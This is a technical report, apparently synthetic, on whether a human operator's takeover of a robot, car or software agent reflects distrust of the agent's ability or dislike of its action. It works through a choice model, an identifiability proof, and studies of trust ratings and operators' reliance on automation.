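# Distrust or dislike: separating an operator's trust in an agent from the operator's preferences when they take over

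## What a takeover records and the two ways to read it

A takeover occurs when a person supervising a robot, a vehicle or a software agent replaces the agent's action with their own. Engineers and psychologists collect takeovers to estimate how far people trust an agent and to teach the agent what people want. The first use assumes that the person took over because they distrusted the agent, and the second assumes that they preferred a different action. The same ambiguity arises when a person overrides a recommendation from a system that only gives advice, or interrupts a software agent partway through a job.

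Suppose a robot arm is clearing a dinner table while its owner watches. The arm reaches for a wine glass, and the owner stops it. Perhaps the owner did not want the glass moved because there was still wine in it. Or perhaps the owner wanted it cleared but expected the arm to drop it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes the second case. Inexperienced participants stopped their robot from moving a wine glass because they feared it would fall and break, although the robot could handle every object on the table. If they had simply wanted the glass left alone, a video of the scene might look the same.

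If the owner dislikes the action, the agent should stop doing it. A steadier grip would only make the arm better at something the owner does not want. If the owner likes the action but doubts that the arm can do it, the agent should not give up the action. It should show that it can do the job or, where the doubt is justified, become more reliable first.

Researchers have built systems on each reading. The algorithm in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) turns every takeover into a comparison that ranks the human's action above the agent's, whatever the human's reason, and applies the same comparison to several states that it predicts the agent would have reached next. Chen and colleagues, who start from distrust, have their robot move low-risk objects first so that people come to trust it before it reaches for the glass. If the owner did not want the glass moved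 at all, the robot would end up skillfully doing something unwanted, whereas the first algorithm would train the robot out of a task that a merely nervous owner wanted done.

### The decision rule

A simple model of choice makes the two readings precise. The operator (the person supervising) either lets the agent continue, which is a gamble because the agent may succeed or fail, or takes over. The operator takes over when

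b·r_S + (1−b)·r_F < r_T

The symbol b stands for trust in a narrow sense, the probability the operator assigns to the agent carrying out the action as intended. The other three symbols describe the operator's preferences: r_S is the value the operator puts on the agent succeeding, r_F the value of the agent failing, and r_T the value of taking over. The left-hand side is therefore the average value of letting the agent continue, with success and failure weighted by how likely the operator thinks they are. "Success" here means that the agent completes what it set out to do, whether or not the operator wanted it done, so an arm that neatly removes a half-full glass has succeeded even if the operator wanted to keep the glass.

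The stakes are the gap between r_S and r_F. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), which presents a method for training robots from human interventions, gives the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because failure would be worse.

r_T depends on several things, including the operator's self-confidence, which is their belief about how well they would do the task themselves, and the effort of taking over. Korkmaz and Bıyık represent effort by a constant. A takeover becomes likely only when the value of the operator's own action exceeds the expected value of the robot's by more than this constant. In the notation used here, a takeover that requires more effort has a lower r_T.

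Suppose taking over is worth 0, clearing the glass successfully is worth 4, and breaking it is worth −6. An operator who thinks the arm has a 50% chance of success values letting it continue at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, so they take over. With these values, the operator lets the arm continue only if b is at least 0.6. In general, when r_T lies between r_F and r_S, this threshold is (r_T − r_F)/(r_S − r_F).

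People do not follow such a rule exactly. They hesitate, misjudge and sometimes act on a whim, so the model needs a measure of choice noise, written k. The usual way to add it is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P(takeover) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·[r_T − b·r_S − (1−b)·r_F]))

The term in square brackets is the advantage of taking over. When it is zero, the probability is one half. When k is high, small differences in value decide the choice, and when k = 0 the probability is one half whatever the advantage. For the operator above, whose advantage from taking over is 1, the probability is about 52% at k = 0.1, 73% at k = 1 and over 99% at k = 5. Chen and colleagues use this form with the value of a takeover set to 0 and, in effect, k set to 1. Korkmaz and Bıyık use a similar form based on the normal distribution.

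### Dislike and distrust defined

Dislike means that r_S is below r_T. The operator would rather take over than see the agent succeed, so they would take over even if they were certain it would succeed. With choice noise, a takeover would still be more likely than not in that case. Distrust means that r_S is above r_T but b is too low. The operator wants the agent to succeed and would leave it alone if b were high enough.

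How low is "too low" depends on the stakes. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. One driver who took over to avoid a head-on collision said "I think that it would have corrected itself" but worried about the repercussions if it had not. This driver's b was apparently quite high, but the takeover still counts as distrust under the definition because even a small doubt is enough when the risk is a head-on collision.

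The table below sets such an operator beside two others. The numbers are again invented, with r_T = 0 and k = 1.

| Operator | b | r_S | r_F | Value of letting the agent continue | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that the agent can do it | 0.5 | 4 | −6 | −1 | 73% |
| Thinks success likely, dreads failure | 0.95 | 4 | −96 | −1 | 73% |
| Is sure of success, does not want it | 1 | −1 | −6 | −1 | 73% |

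All three operators take over equally often, which hints at why takeover records alone cannot separate distrust from dislike. The remedies differ, however. Better evidence of reliability could win over the first two operators, though limiting the damage from a failure might win over the second faster. Such evidence would probably do little for the third, who already expects the agent to succeed.

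Both conditions come in degrees. Suppose an operator values success at only 0.5, taking over at 0 and failure at −6. The agent needs a b of about 0.92, so an operator with a b of 0.9 takes over. Under the definition, this counts as distrust, but valuing success slightly more would have prevented the takeover just as well as a slightly higher b. An operator can also dislike an action and doubt that the agent could manage it, in which case removing the doubt would leave the dislike in place.

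Drivers' own accounts often mix distrust and dislike. One driver Nordhoff interviewed said of the car, "it doesn't drive like me", which sounds like dislike, but also described taking over quickly when uncomfortable, and discomfort may well include fear of a mistake. Others took over because they enjoy driving, for instance on a joyride or in the mountains. This is formally dislike, since r_S is below r_T, but the reason is that r_T is unusually high, and nothing in the car's behaviour needs correcting. So even when we are confident that a driver took over out of dislike, we still don't know whether the agent should change what it does or just hand over control when asked.

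In ordinary speech, "trust" covers more than b does. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) separates trust in a robot's capability from trust in its intention. The paper's example is a passenger who believes an autonomous car can navigate a complex environment but suspects it will get around road safety to arrive sooner. Doubt about capability is a low b. The passenger's suspicion is closer to a low r_S, because the car would competently carry out a plan the passenger objects to. Most people would call both distrust, but under the definitions used here the second is mainly dislike, and it calls for a change in what the car does.

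Researchers also disagree about how to define trust. Some treat it as a subjective probability, as this report does. Xie and colleagues report the objection that a probability alone ignores the risk of the task, and they define trust as a summary of past experience with the robot that helps a person predict what it will do. The decision rule includes that risk in r_F and the stakes, so b can remain a probability. Chen and colleagues use "trust" for general confidence in the robot, and derive from it a separate belief about success with each object. Only that belief corresponds to b.

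### What a takeover log contains

For each moment at which the operator could have stepped in, a typical log records the state of the world, the agent's action, whether the operator took over and, if so, what the operator did instead. Korkmaz and Bıyık store the state, the robot's action, the human's action and the next state, and leave the human's action undefined when nobody intervenes. They point out that moments without an intervention are informative too, since an operator who could have intervened and did not presumably found the robot's behaviour good enough. But these moments also mix trust with preferences. An operator may hold back because they think success is very likely, or because they want it so much that a moderate chance is worth taking.

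Logs from real vehicles can contain far more detail. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) publishes 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the driving assistance switched off. It includes video of the road, the car's speed and steering, the driver's pedal use, the automation's commands and planned motion, and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

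Even so, such a record leaves out most of what the decision rule needs. It contains neither b nor any of the three values, nor does it include the operator's mental model, meaning what the operator expected the agent to do next. That expectation matters because people often act before the agent does. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the human must decide whether to intervene without seeing the robot's action at that moment. An operator may therefore take over to prevent something the agent was never going to do, while the log pairs the takeover with the harmless action the agent had chosen.

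Wang and Zhou are explicit about such gaps. The timing of a driver's inputs does not always show what started a disengagement, their model of human braking does not show what each driver expected, and the data do not show how a conflict would have developed if the assistance had stayed on. The last gap exists because a takeover usually prevents anyone from learning whether it was necessary. As one driver Nordhoff interviewed said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened".

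Better records can close some of the gaps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and data for robots, recommends that intervention records preserve what triggered the takeover, the action the robot proposed, the action it then executed and the outcome. It also recommends recording the purpose of the correction, since pulling a robot back from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to finish the task. Knowing the purpose would help, but it may not separate distrust from dislike, since an operator could pull an arm back from a glass for either reason. Experimenters can also ask people directly, as Chen and colleagues did with a trust questionnaire after each of the robot's attempts.

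### Three terms from statistics

Trust is a latent variable, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it through a model. Similarly, a teacher sees only a pupil's test marks and infers the pupil's grasp of arithmetic from them by assuming how the two are related.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose a café shows only the total on each bill, and everyone orders one coffee and one slice of cake. A thousand bills for 9 euros reveal no more about the price of the coffee than a single bill does. One additional bill for two coffees and a slice of cake would be enough to work it out. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the concept in economics, Lewbel (2018) notes that identification comes before any estimation. Too small a sample is a different problem, which more data of the same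 kind can fix.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent under a given design if they predict exactly the same data under that design. For example, a neighbour who looks across only at midnight sees a dark house whether the family is asleep or on holiday. A different design, such as looking at dinner time, could tell the two apart.

Economists encountered a similar problem much earlier. Each recorded price and quantity of a good depends on both supply and demand, just as each takeover depends on both what the operator believes and what the operator wants. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with recognising the difficulty in 1915, when he pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upward, was really a supply curve. Shifts in demand had traced out the supply curve. For takeovers, the counterpart would be something that shifts b without changing the operator's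 values.

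## Why takeover records alone cannot divide trust from preference

Suppose an operator took over 73% of the recorded times a robot arm reached for a wine glass, and an analyst wants to work out how far the operator trusted the arm. The takeover rate is one number, but the choice model has five unknowns: trust (b), the three values (r_S, r_F and r_T) and choice noise (k). For every b strictly between 0 and 1, the analyst can find values that produce this rate, so they cannot determine b from the rate alone.

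### The proof

If P is the takeover rate, the choice model can be turned around to give

ln(P / (1−P)) = k·[r_T − b·r_S − (1−b)·r_F]

The left-hand side, written L below, is the log-odds of a takeover. It is 0 when the operator takes over half the time and about 1 when they take over 73% of the time.

For one operator in one situation, the analyst can fix two of the unknowns by convention, setting r_T = 0 and k = 1. The model has no built-in zero or unit for values, so adding the same amount to r_S, r_F and r_T changes no choice, and neither does doubling all three while halving k. Neither convention affects whether r_S is above or below r_T, so the difference between distrust and dislike remains.

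Now choose any b strictly between 0 and 1, and any r_F. Exactly one r_S then fits:

r_S = [r_T − (1−b)·r_F − L/k] / b

This works for every such b, so even unlimited records of the same situation could not rule any of them out, and b is therefore not identifiable.

Knowing how bad a failure is would not be enough to separate trust from preference. With r_F = −4, r_T = 0 and k = 1, the solution becomes r_S = 3/b − 4, or equivalently b × (r_S − r_F) = 3. The log therefore determines the product of trust (b) and stakes (r_S − r_F), but neither factor separately.

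### Operators A and B

Operator A thinks the arm has an even chance of succeeding (b = 0.5) and values success at 2. Operator B thinks the arm will probably succeed (b = 0.8) but values success at −0.25. Both value failure at −4 and taking over at 0. A values leaving the arm alone at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, and B values it at 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1. Both therefore take over 73% of the time, although A distrusts the arm and B dislikes what it is doing.

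The table adds three more operators who fit the same log. Its last column gives what the takeover rate would be if the operator became certain that the arm would succeed.

| b | r_S | Reading | Takeover rate now | Takeover rate if certain of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | Distrust | 73% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 (operator A) | 2 | Distrust | 73% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 0 | Borderline | 73% | 50% |
| 0.8 (operator B) | −0.25 | Dislike | 73% | 56% |
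| 0.95 | −0.84 | Dislike | 73% | 70% |

Perfecting the arm's grip would solve most of the problem for A, but B would still take over more often than not. B's takeover rate would fall somewhat, because B had also been a little worried about breakage, so a modest drop in takeovers after an improvement does not show that distrust was the main cause.

The log does rule out some predictions. If the three fixed numbers are right, an operator who was certain the agent would succeed could take over at any rate from almost 0 to 73%, but not above 73%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly studies which actions an AI system might take in new conditions when its past behaviour only partly reveals its picture of the world.

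### More records of the same kind

A and B give the same probability to every entry in the log, so an analyst who begins by thinking them equally likely will still think so after ten million entries. More records would only make the estimate of the takeover rate more precise. Its standard error would be about 4 percentage points with a hundred records and about 0.4 with ten thousand.

Adding other objects does not help by itself, because the operator may have a different b and a different r_S for each one. Ten objects would then give ten takeover rates but twenty unknowns, even if the analyst knew everything else.

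Researchers who study long sequences of decisions face the same shortage. Machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what someone values from their choices, and economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both and explain that choices reveal only differences in value between actions. Recovering preferences and beliefs together requires further restrictions. By their count, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns but only ten independent choice probabilities.

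### If the values are known

An analyst who knows all three values and k can calculate b directly:

b = (r_T − r_F − L/k) / (r_S − r_F)

Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, although they also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take. When an operator watches a robot clear a table, there is no score to justify a similar assumption about how much the operator values each outcome.

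Rough knowledge of the values still gives bounds on b. In the example, b = 3/(r_S + 4), so if r_S is between 1 and 2, b must be between 0.5 and 0.6. If the analyst knows only that the operator would rather see the arm succeed than take over, b must be below 0.75.

Bounds on b are possible even when k is unknown, as long as k is positive. With A's values, an operator who takes over more than half the time must have a b below 4/6, or about 0.67. Suppose the same operator usually lets the arm move a plastic cup, which they value in the same way except that the loss from dropping it is only 1. The threshold for the cup is 1/3, so if the operator trusts the arm equally with both objects, b must be between about 0.33 and 0.67. A third object with a threshold between these two would narrow the range.

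Analysts often supply a known value by assumption. Chen and colleagues, for instance, set the value of a takeover to 0 throughout. In a single situation this is the harmless convention described above, but across situations it assumes that a takeover is always worth the same to the operator. Taking over a car in heavy traffic may be much harder work than on an empty road. Rawat and Rust warn that if the value fixed in advance is wrong, the other estimated values will be wrong too, even though the model fits the observed choices perfectly. Its predictions for a changed environment may then fail.

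### If the beliefs are known

An observer who knows a person's beliefs can learn a good deal about that person's values from their decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a person who makes many yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor treats a patient when the probability of a heart attack reaches a threshold c. The more the doctor dreads missing a heart attack compared with treating a patient unnecessarily, the lower c is.

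If an observer knows the probability in each case, c is the point at which the doctor's decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions the observer needs to locate it. When the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives 74 decisions for locating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Uncertainty makes the doctor's preferences easier to learn. If every case were obvious, no number of decisions would locate c, because doctors with very different priorities would all treat the same patients.

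Their threshold also applies to takeovers. If "yes" means letting the agent continue, c is the threshold for b given earlier, (r_T − r_F)/(r_S − r_F). An analyst who knew b in many situations with the same values could find this threshold and learn how the operator weighs a failure against an unnecessary takeover.

But the result depends on two assumptions. One is that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. For takeovers, this means that leaving a successful agent alone is better than taking over, so r_S must be above r_T, which rules out dislike from the start. For operator B the formula gives a threshold of 1.07, and no probability can be that high.

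The other assumption is that the observer and the decision maker both know the true probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that observers rarely do, and point to statistical methods for estimating them. But a good estimate of how often the arm succeeds may be a poor estimate of what the operator believes. Someone with operator A's values should let the arm continue once its chance of success reaches 0.67, but if they always underestimate that chance by 0.3, they will wait until it is 0.97. An observer who knows r_S and r_T, and treats the true chance as the operator's belief, would conclude that the operator values failure at −58 rather than −4.

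Laidlaw and Russell extend their results to imperfect decision makers, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But that doctor still uses the best rule available for that evidence, unlike an operator who always underrates the arm.

Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one. Suppose operator A is watching an arm that succeeds 80% of the time. An analyst who assumes rational expectations sets b to 0.8 and, using the other known numbers, calculates r_S as −0.25, which describes operator B instead. The analyst has mistaken A's distrust for dislike and could not detect the error from the log.

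In longer tasks, some ambiguity about an operator's preferences remains even when their beliefs are known. If someone gets a bonus for entering a room and is charged the same amount for leaving it, adjusted for any delay, their best route stays the same, so we cannot tell from their route whether the bonus exists. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a family of rewards differing in this way fits the same behaviour, however rich the data.

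### How false beliefs alter feedback

Most methods for learning values from human feedback assume that the person and the learning system share beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether people's feedback depends on their own beliefs, including mistaken ones. The 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped a character called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes. All participants had the same goal, and none saw Elfie walk, so they could not correct their beliefs from experience.

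Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route into a new shape, and placing obstacles that cut a route short. Placing obstacles is a variant of takeover, closer to an interruption, because the agent then replanned the rest of the route itself.

People who had read the warning thought slipping more likely and favoured more cautious routes. Slip ratings accounted for an estimated 0.59 standard deviations of this shift in feedback among participants whose map showed grass and 0.33 among those whose map showed ice. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so replacing takeovers with comparisons would probably not remove the problem.

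This is good evidence that beliefs can change feedback while the goal stays fixed, but the slip ratings do not explain the whole shift. After the researchers accounted for the ratings, a shift of 0.48 standard deviations remained on grass and 0.66 on ice. Some of this may be belief that the five-point scale failed to capture. Some participants may also have followed the tone of the warning, although the researchers tried to describe the ground without telling anyone what to do. The link between ratings and feedback is also less secure than the effect of the instructions, because the researchers randomised the instructions but only measured the ratings.

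A system that learned from this feedback could mistake people's fear of slipping for enjoyment of long routes. The trial did not train such a system, so it did not measure how large the resulting errors would be. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang, who found that ignoring false beliefs can lead a system to infer the opposite of what a person wants.

Watching the agent might correct a false belief about it, but an operator who always takes over before the arm touches the glass will never see the arm put a glass down safely.

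### A change that moves only one

We can also distinguish beliefs from values if something changes one but not the other. For example, the operator might have to pay a fine whenever the arm breaks a glass. If the fine lowers r_F by 4 and nothing else changes, A's takeover rate rises from 73% to 95%, while B's rises only to 86%. The fine affects A more because A thinks a breakage is more likely.

The fine raises the log-odds of a takeover by k × (1−b) × 4, so an analyst who knows k can solve for b. To find k, the analyst could pay the operator a known amount for each takeover, which raises the log-odds by k times the payment. Both steps assume that money changes only the values. An operator who took a large fine as a hint that the arm often breaks things would also lower b.

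Changing the chance of success instead would reveal the operator's values. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that a person's rewards can be identified, up to a constant, if researchers observe the person in two environments where actions lead to outcomes with sufficiently different probabilities. This again requires knowing what the person believes about each environment. The experiment described later tries to meet that requirement by announcing the agent's success rate.

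### Without a model of choice

All of this assumes that operators weigh values by probabilities and then choose with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes every bias and false belief, so an operator's b would be part of it.

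They first prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. An operator who takes over at every wine glass could therefore have any preferences, since their planner could make them take over there regardless. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation.

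Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that a person wants nothing and acts purely from habit. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the opposite and is reliably bad at getting it. The mirror image of operator A has r_S = −2, r_F = 4 and k = −1. This operator wants the glass to break, but tends to choose whatever they value less, and so takes over 73% of the time.

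Their case against simplicity is weaker where it relies on the sensible explanation being more complex than the absurd ones. The mirror images do not depend on this claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture and support mostly with qualitative arguments, for instance that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as one. But an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour, much as complicated laws of physics might be the shortest account of what physicists observe. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer called a related assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, then found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

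A more practical objection is that modest assumptions about people are enough. We judge what other people want every day, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let us infer the rest from data. A follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, gives the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. The post acknowledges the reply that this uncertainty need not persist. How Alice treats Bob away from the table would probably show which she wants.

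For takeovers, evidence from outside the log could help in the same way. An owner who carries the wine glasses to the sink herself whenever the robot is switched off probably wants them cleared. Without such evidence, we can still make assumptions about the operator. Assuming that people tend to choose what they value more rules out A's mirror image and the person who acts purely from habit. We can also assume that success is better than failure and that failure is worse than taking over. But operators A and B satisfy all of these assumptions, so we still cannot distinguish them from the log alone.

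We need a stronger assumption to choose between A and B. If we assume that the operator wants the arm to succeed, only A is left, but we have ruled out dislike before looking at the data. If we assume instead that the operator believes the arm succeeds 80% of the time, only B is left, but we have ruled out the possibility that a nervous operator underrates a capable arm.

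## Plant operators and drivers who rate their own trust

The simplest evidence from outside the log is the operator's own trust rating. For decades, researchers have asked operators how much they trust a system and measured this alongside their choices. If operators A and B reported b exactly, A would rate the arm 50 out of 100 and B would rate it 80. An analyst who knew the other numbers could then tell that A distrusts the arm while B dislikes what it is doing.

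The ratings would have to be accurate, though. If B rated the arm 70 because B was annoyed with it or avoided high marks, the analyst would calculate an r_S of about 0.29 and wrongly conclude that B wanted the arm to succeed.

### A simulated pasteurisation plant

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use three automatic controllers or control the process by hand. They also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the task, in which operators managed two pumps and a heater and tried to produce as much orange juice as possible without burning it.

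Lee introduced brief and continuous faults into the plant. A fault lowered trust gradually, over several trials. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, also found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and operators carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

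Lee and Moray called this persistence a bias towards manual control. They concluded that effort did not explain it, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. The operators may have overrated their own skill, doubted the automation or wanted to stay in charge, but we cannot tell which from their choices alone.

Lee and Moray then built a time-series model, which predicts how much operators use the automation partly from how much they used it before. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the version published in 1994. In slightly simplified notation, it is

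U(t) = φ·U(t−1) + A₁·[T(t) − SC(t)] + A₂·bias + noise

U is the percentage of automatic control, T the trust rating and SC the self-confidence rating. φ measures how strongly current use depends on past use, and the bias is each operator's leaning towards manual control. A switch to manual is a takeover, but the model predicts the share of automatic control rather than individual takeovers.

According to Lee, the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers, and it also worked under different fault conditions. This is a good fit, but the ratings may not account for all of it. Operators tend to stay in the mode they are already using, so past use alone might have predicted much of the variance.

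### What the bias contains

The difference between trust and self-confidence follows from the decision rule if we make one assumption, which is that success is worth the same to the operator whoever achieves it, and so is failure. Let s be the operator's self-confidence, expressed as a probability of success. Let m be anything else that makes manual control more or less attractive, such as enjoying the work or resenting the effort. Then r_T = s·r_S + (1−s)·r_F + m, and the advantage of taking over is

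(s − b)·(r_S − r_F) + m

The first part is self-confidence minus trust, multiplied by the stakes. The weight A₁ in Lee and Moray's equation therefore reflects both the stakes and the choice noise. The second part, m, does not depend on either rating, so an operator's liking for manual control becomes part of the bias. Dislike in the sense defined earlier requires m, because without it taking over could at best be as good as letting the agent succeed.

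But the bias also includes errors in the ratings. Suppose the stakes are 10 and k is 1. One operator rates accurately and values manual control for its own sake at 1. Another places no such value on manual control but always rates trust 10 points too high. For any given pair of ratings, both take over equally often, so we can't tell from their ratings and takeovers which operator likes manual control and which one rates trust too high.

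In Lee's third experiment, operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation, so the bias was probably not just an accident of the fitting. But someone can have a negative attitude towards automation either because they expect it to fail or because they like doing things themselves.

Gao and Lee treat the bias as a matter of belief. In their model, operators start with different amounts of trust and self-confidence because of their predispositions, their work experience and what others have told them. They call the difference between trust and self-confidence "preference", although it includes no values in the sense used here. The theory of choice they extend includes payoffs for each outcome, but they replace these with the difference in capability between the automation and the operator.

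This suggests that how long a bias lasts could show which kind it is. A mistaken starting belief should fade as the operator gains experience, whereas a liking for manual control could last indefinitely. But the belief can fade only if the operator sees the automation at work. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe even when they are not using it from automation whose capability they can see only by using it. If operators have to use the automation to see what it can do, a low b could keep them in manual control for as long as a liking for manual control would.

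Gao and Lee tested their model on data from a separate study of 24 people. Every trial began under automatic control, so everyone saw the automation working. In one of the four conditions, the model explained 79% of the variance with the mild bias towards automation that Gao and Lee chose, 77% with no bias, and 75% with a strong bias towards manual control, but only 29% with a strong bias towards automation. The data therefore give little indication of whether the operators initially favoured automatic or manual control.

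### Trust without a reward function

Williams and colleagues doubt that the difference between trust and self-confidence is enough to predict what people do. They cite a study in which people relied on a system they trusted less than themselves. They instead let trust and self-confidence influence each other over time. The decision rule allows for the study's result, since a person may accept slightly worse results to avoid the effort of doing the task (a negative m).

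In their experiment, 340 people steered a penguin past six obstacles in an online game. Before each of ten rounds, they chose whether to switch on an assistant that scaled their mouse movements up or down. Declining help in advance is only a variant of takeover, because the assistant never had full control. After each round, participants rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100.

Williams and colleagues fitted a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which a hidden state changes from step to step and researchers see only signs of it. In their model, the hidden state is the participant's trust and self-confidence, each either high or low. Its changes depend on the level of assistance and on whether the participant's performance improved. The visible signs are the choice to use the assistant and the self-confidence rating. The researchers used the trust ratings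 only to check the results, not to fit the model.

This model omits the reward function that models of this kind normally include. That function usually defines what an automated system should aim for, so that engineers can work out how the system should act. It would not have described the participants' own preferences, but without it, nothing in the model represents what anyone wants. In the model, participants use the assistant at a fixed rate in each hidden state, without weighing outcomes. When self-confidence is high, that rate is 89% with high trust and 10% with low trust.

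If a self-confident participant declines help once, the probability that they are in the low-trust state rises from 50% to 89%. It rises by the same amount if they think the assistant is excellent but decline because they enjoy steering alone. In Lee and Moray's equation, an individual bias could account for this preference. Williams and colleagues fit the same probabilities to everyone, so a lasting preference for playing unaided would mostly look like low trust.

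The name "trust" also reflects an assumption that people rely more on automation they trust. Williams and colleagues relied partly on this assumption to name the states, which the fitting leaves unnamed. It does little to tell the two trust states apart when self-confidence is low, because the participant then uses the assistant 51% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The model estimates something closer to a willingness to accept help, at a given level of self-confidence, than to b.

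The trust ratings offer an independent check. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.69 at predicting whether participants reported high or low trust. It scored 0.72 at predicting whether they used the assistant, while predictions based on the difference between their trust and self-confidence ratings scored 0.58. The hidden state is therefore related to what people call trust. But if people also give low trust ratings to an assistant they merely dislike, this agreement doesn't show that the hidden state excludes preferences.

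### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, keeps values in the model but writes them in an unusual way. It represents what people want as prior beliefs about what they will observe. A driver who strongly wants to avoid a collision, for example, has a prior that gives collisions a very low probability. The driver then favours actions that they expect to lead to the observations the prior makes likely. In simplified form, the value of an action is

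Σ q(o)·ln p(o) + expected information

where q(o) is the probability of observing o if the driver takes the action, and p(o) is the probability of o under the prior that represents the driver's preferences. Trust enters through q and preference through p, which makes the trade-off between them explicit.

However, giving trust and preferences separate places in the formula does not make them identifiable. Suppose two drivers are both certain that taking over would be safe. One has a prior of 99% for a safe outcome and 1% for a collision, and thinks the automation has a 90% chance of avoiding a collision. The other has a prior of 90% and 10%, and puts the automation's chance at 79%. For both drivers, leaving the automation on is about 0.46 worse than taking over in the first part of the formula.

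The expected information from looking could help separate trust from preferences, because it depends on what the driver believes and not on what they prefer. A driver who is unsure what the automation will do has more reason to look. Lee's fourth plant experiment fits this idea, since operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. But real operators may also look more often when a failure would be serious, so monitoring does not measure b alone either.

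*Is trust a belief, observation, or state* compares the beliefs in a fitted active inference model with drivers' answers to trust questionnaires. Reported trust correlated mainly with parameters that affect how quickly a driver accumulates evidence from what they see. This speed is separate from b and the three values. A driver might take over late because they trust the car or because they are slow to notice a hazard. The same parameters correlated with age, so older and younger drivers may differ both in how quickly they accumulate evidence and in how they answer questionnaires.

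In another driving-simulator study of takeovers, an active inference model reproduced when drivers took over. The study found that drivers who reported more trust associated a wider range of conditions with the same state of the environment. Such a driver might need a more extreme observation before deciding that something is wrong. But the link with reported trust is a correlation, and fitting takeover times well does not show that the model has separated beliefs from preferences correctly.

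### Drivers with personal thresholds

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025), sixteen people drove a simulated car that could steer and control its own speed, and they could switch the automation on and off as they liked. At some intersections, the researchers paused the simulation and asked the drivers to rate their trust, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The paper's model predicts how each of the three changes between ratings as the car enters and leaves construction zones.

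Each driver has a personal threshold for each rating. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold or workload is above its threshold. The reasoning behind the last condition is that a busy driver has more use for help.

The model predicted whether the automation was on with more than 80% accuracy for 13 of the 16 drivers. Accuracy was 100% for two of these drivers, but only because the model predicted that they would never switch, and they never did. Jeevanandam and Jain also refitted the model for seven drivers on the first half of the data and tested it on the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them but fell to 41% and 36% for two others.

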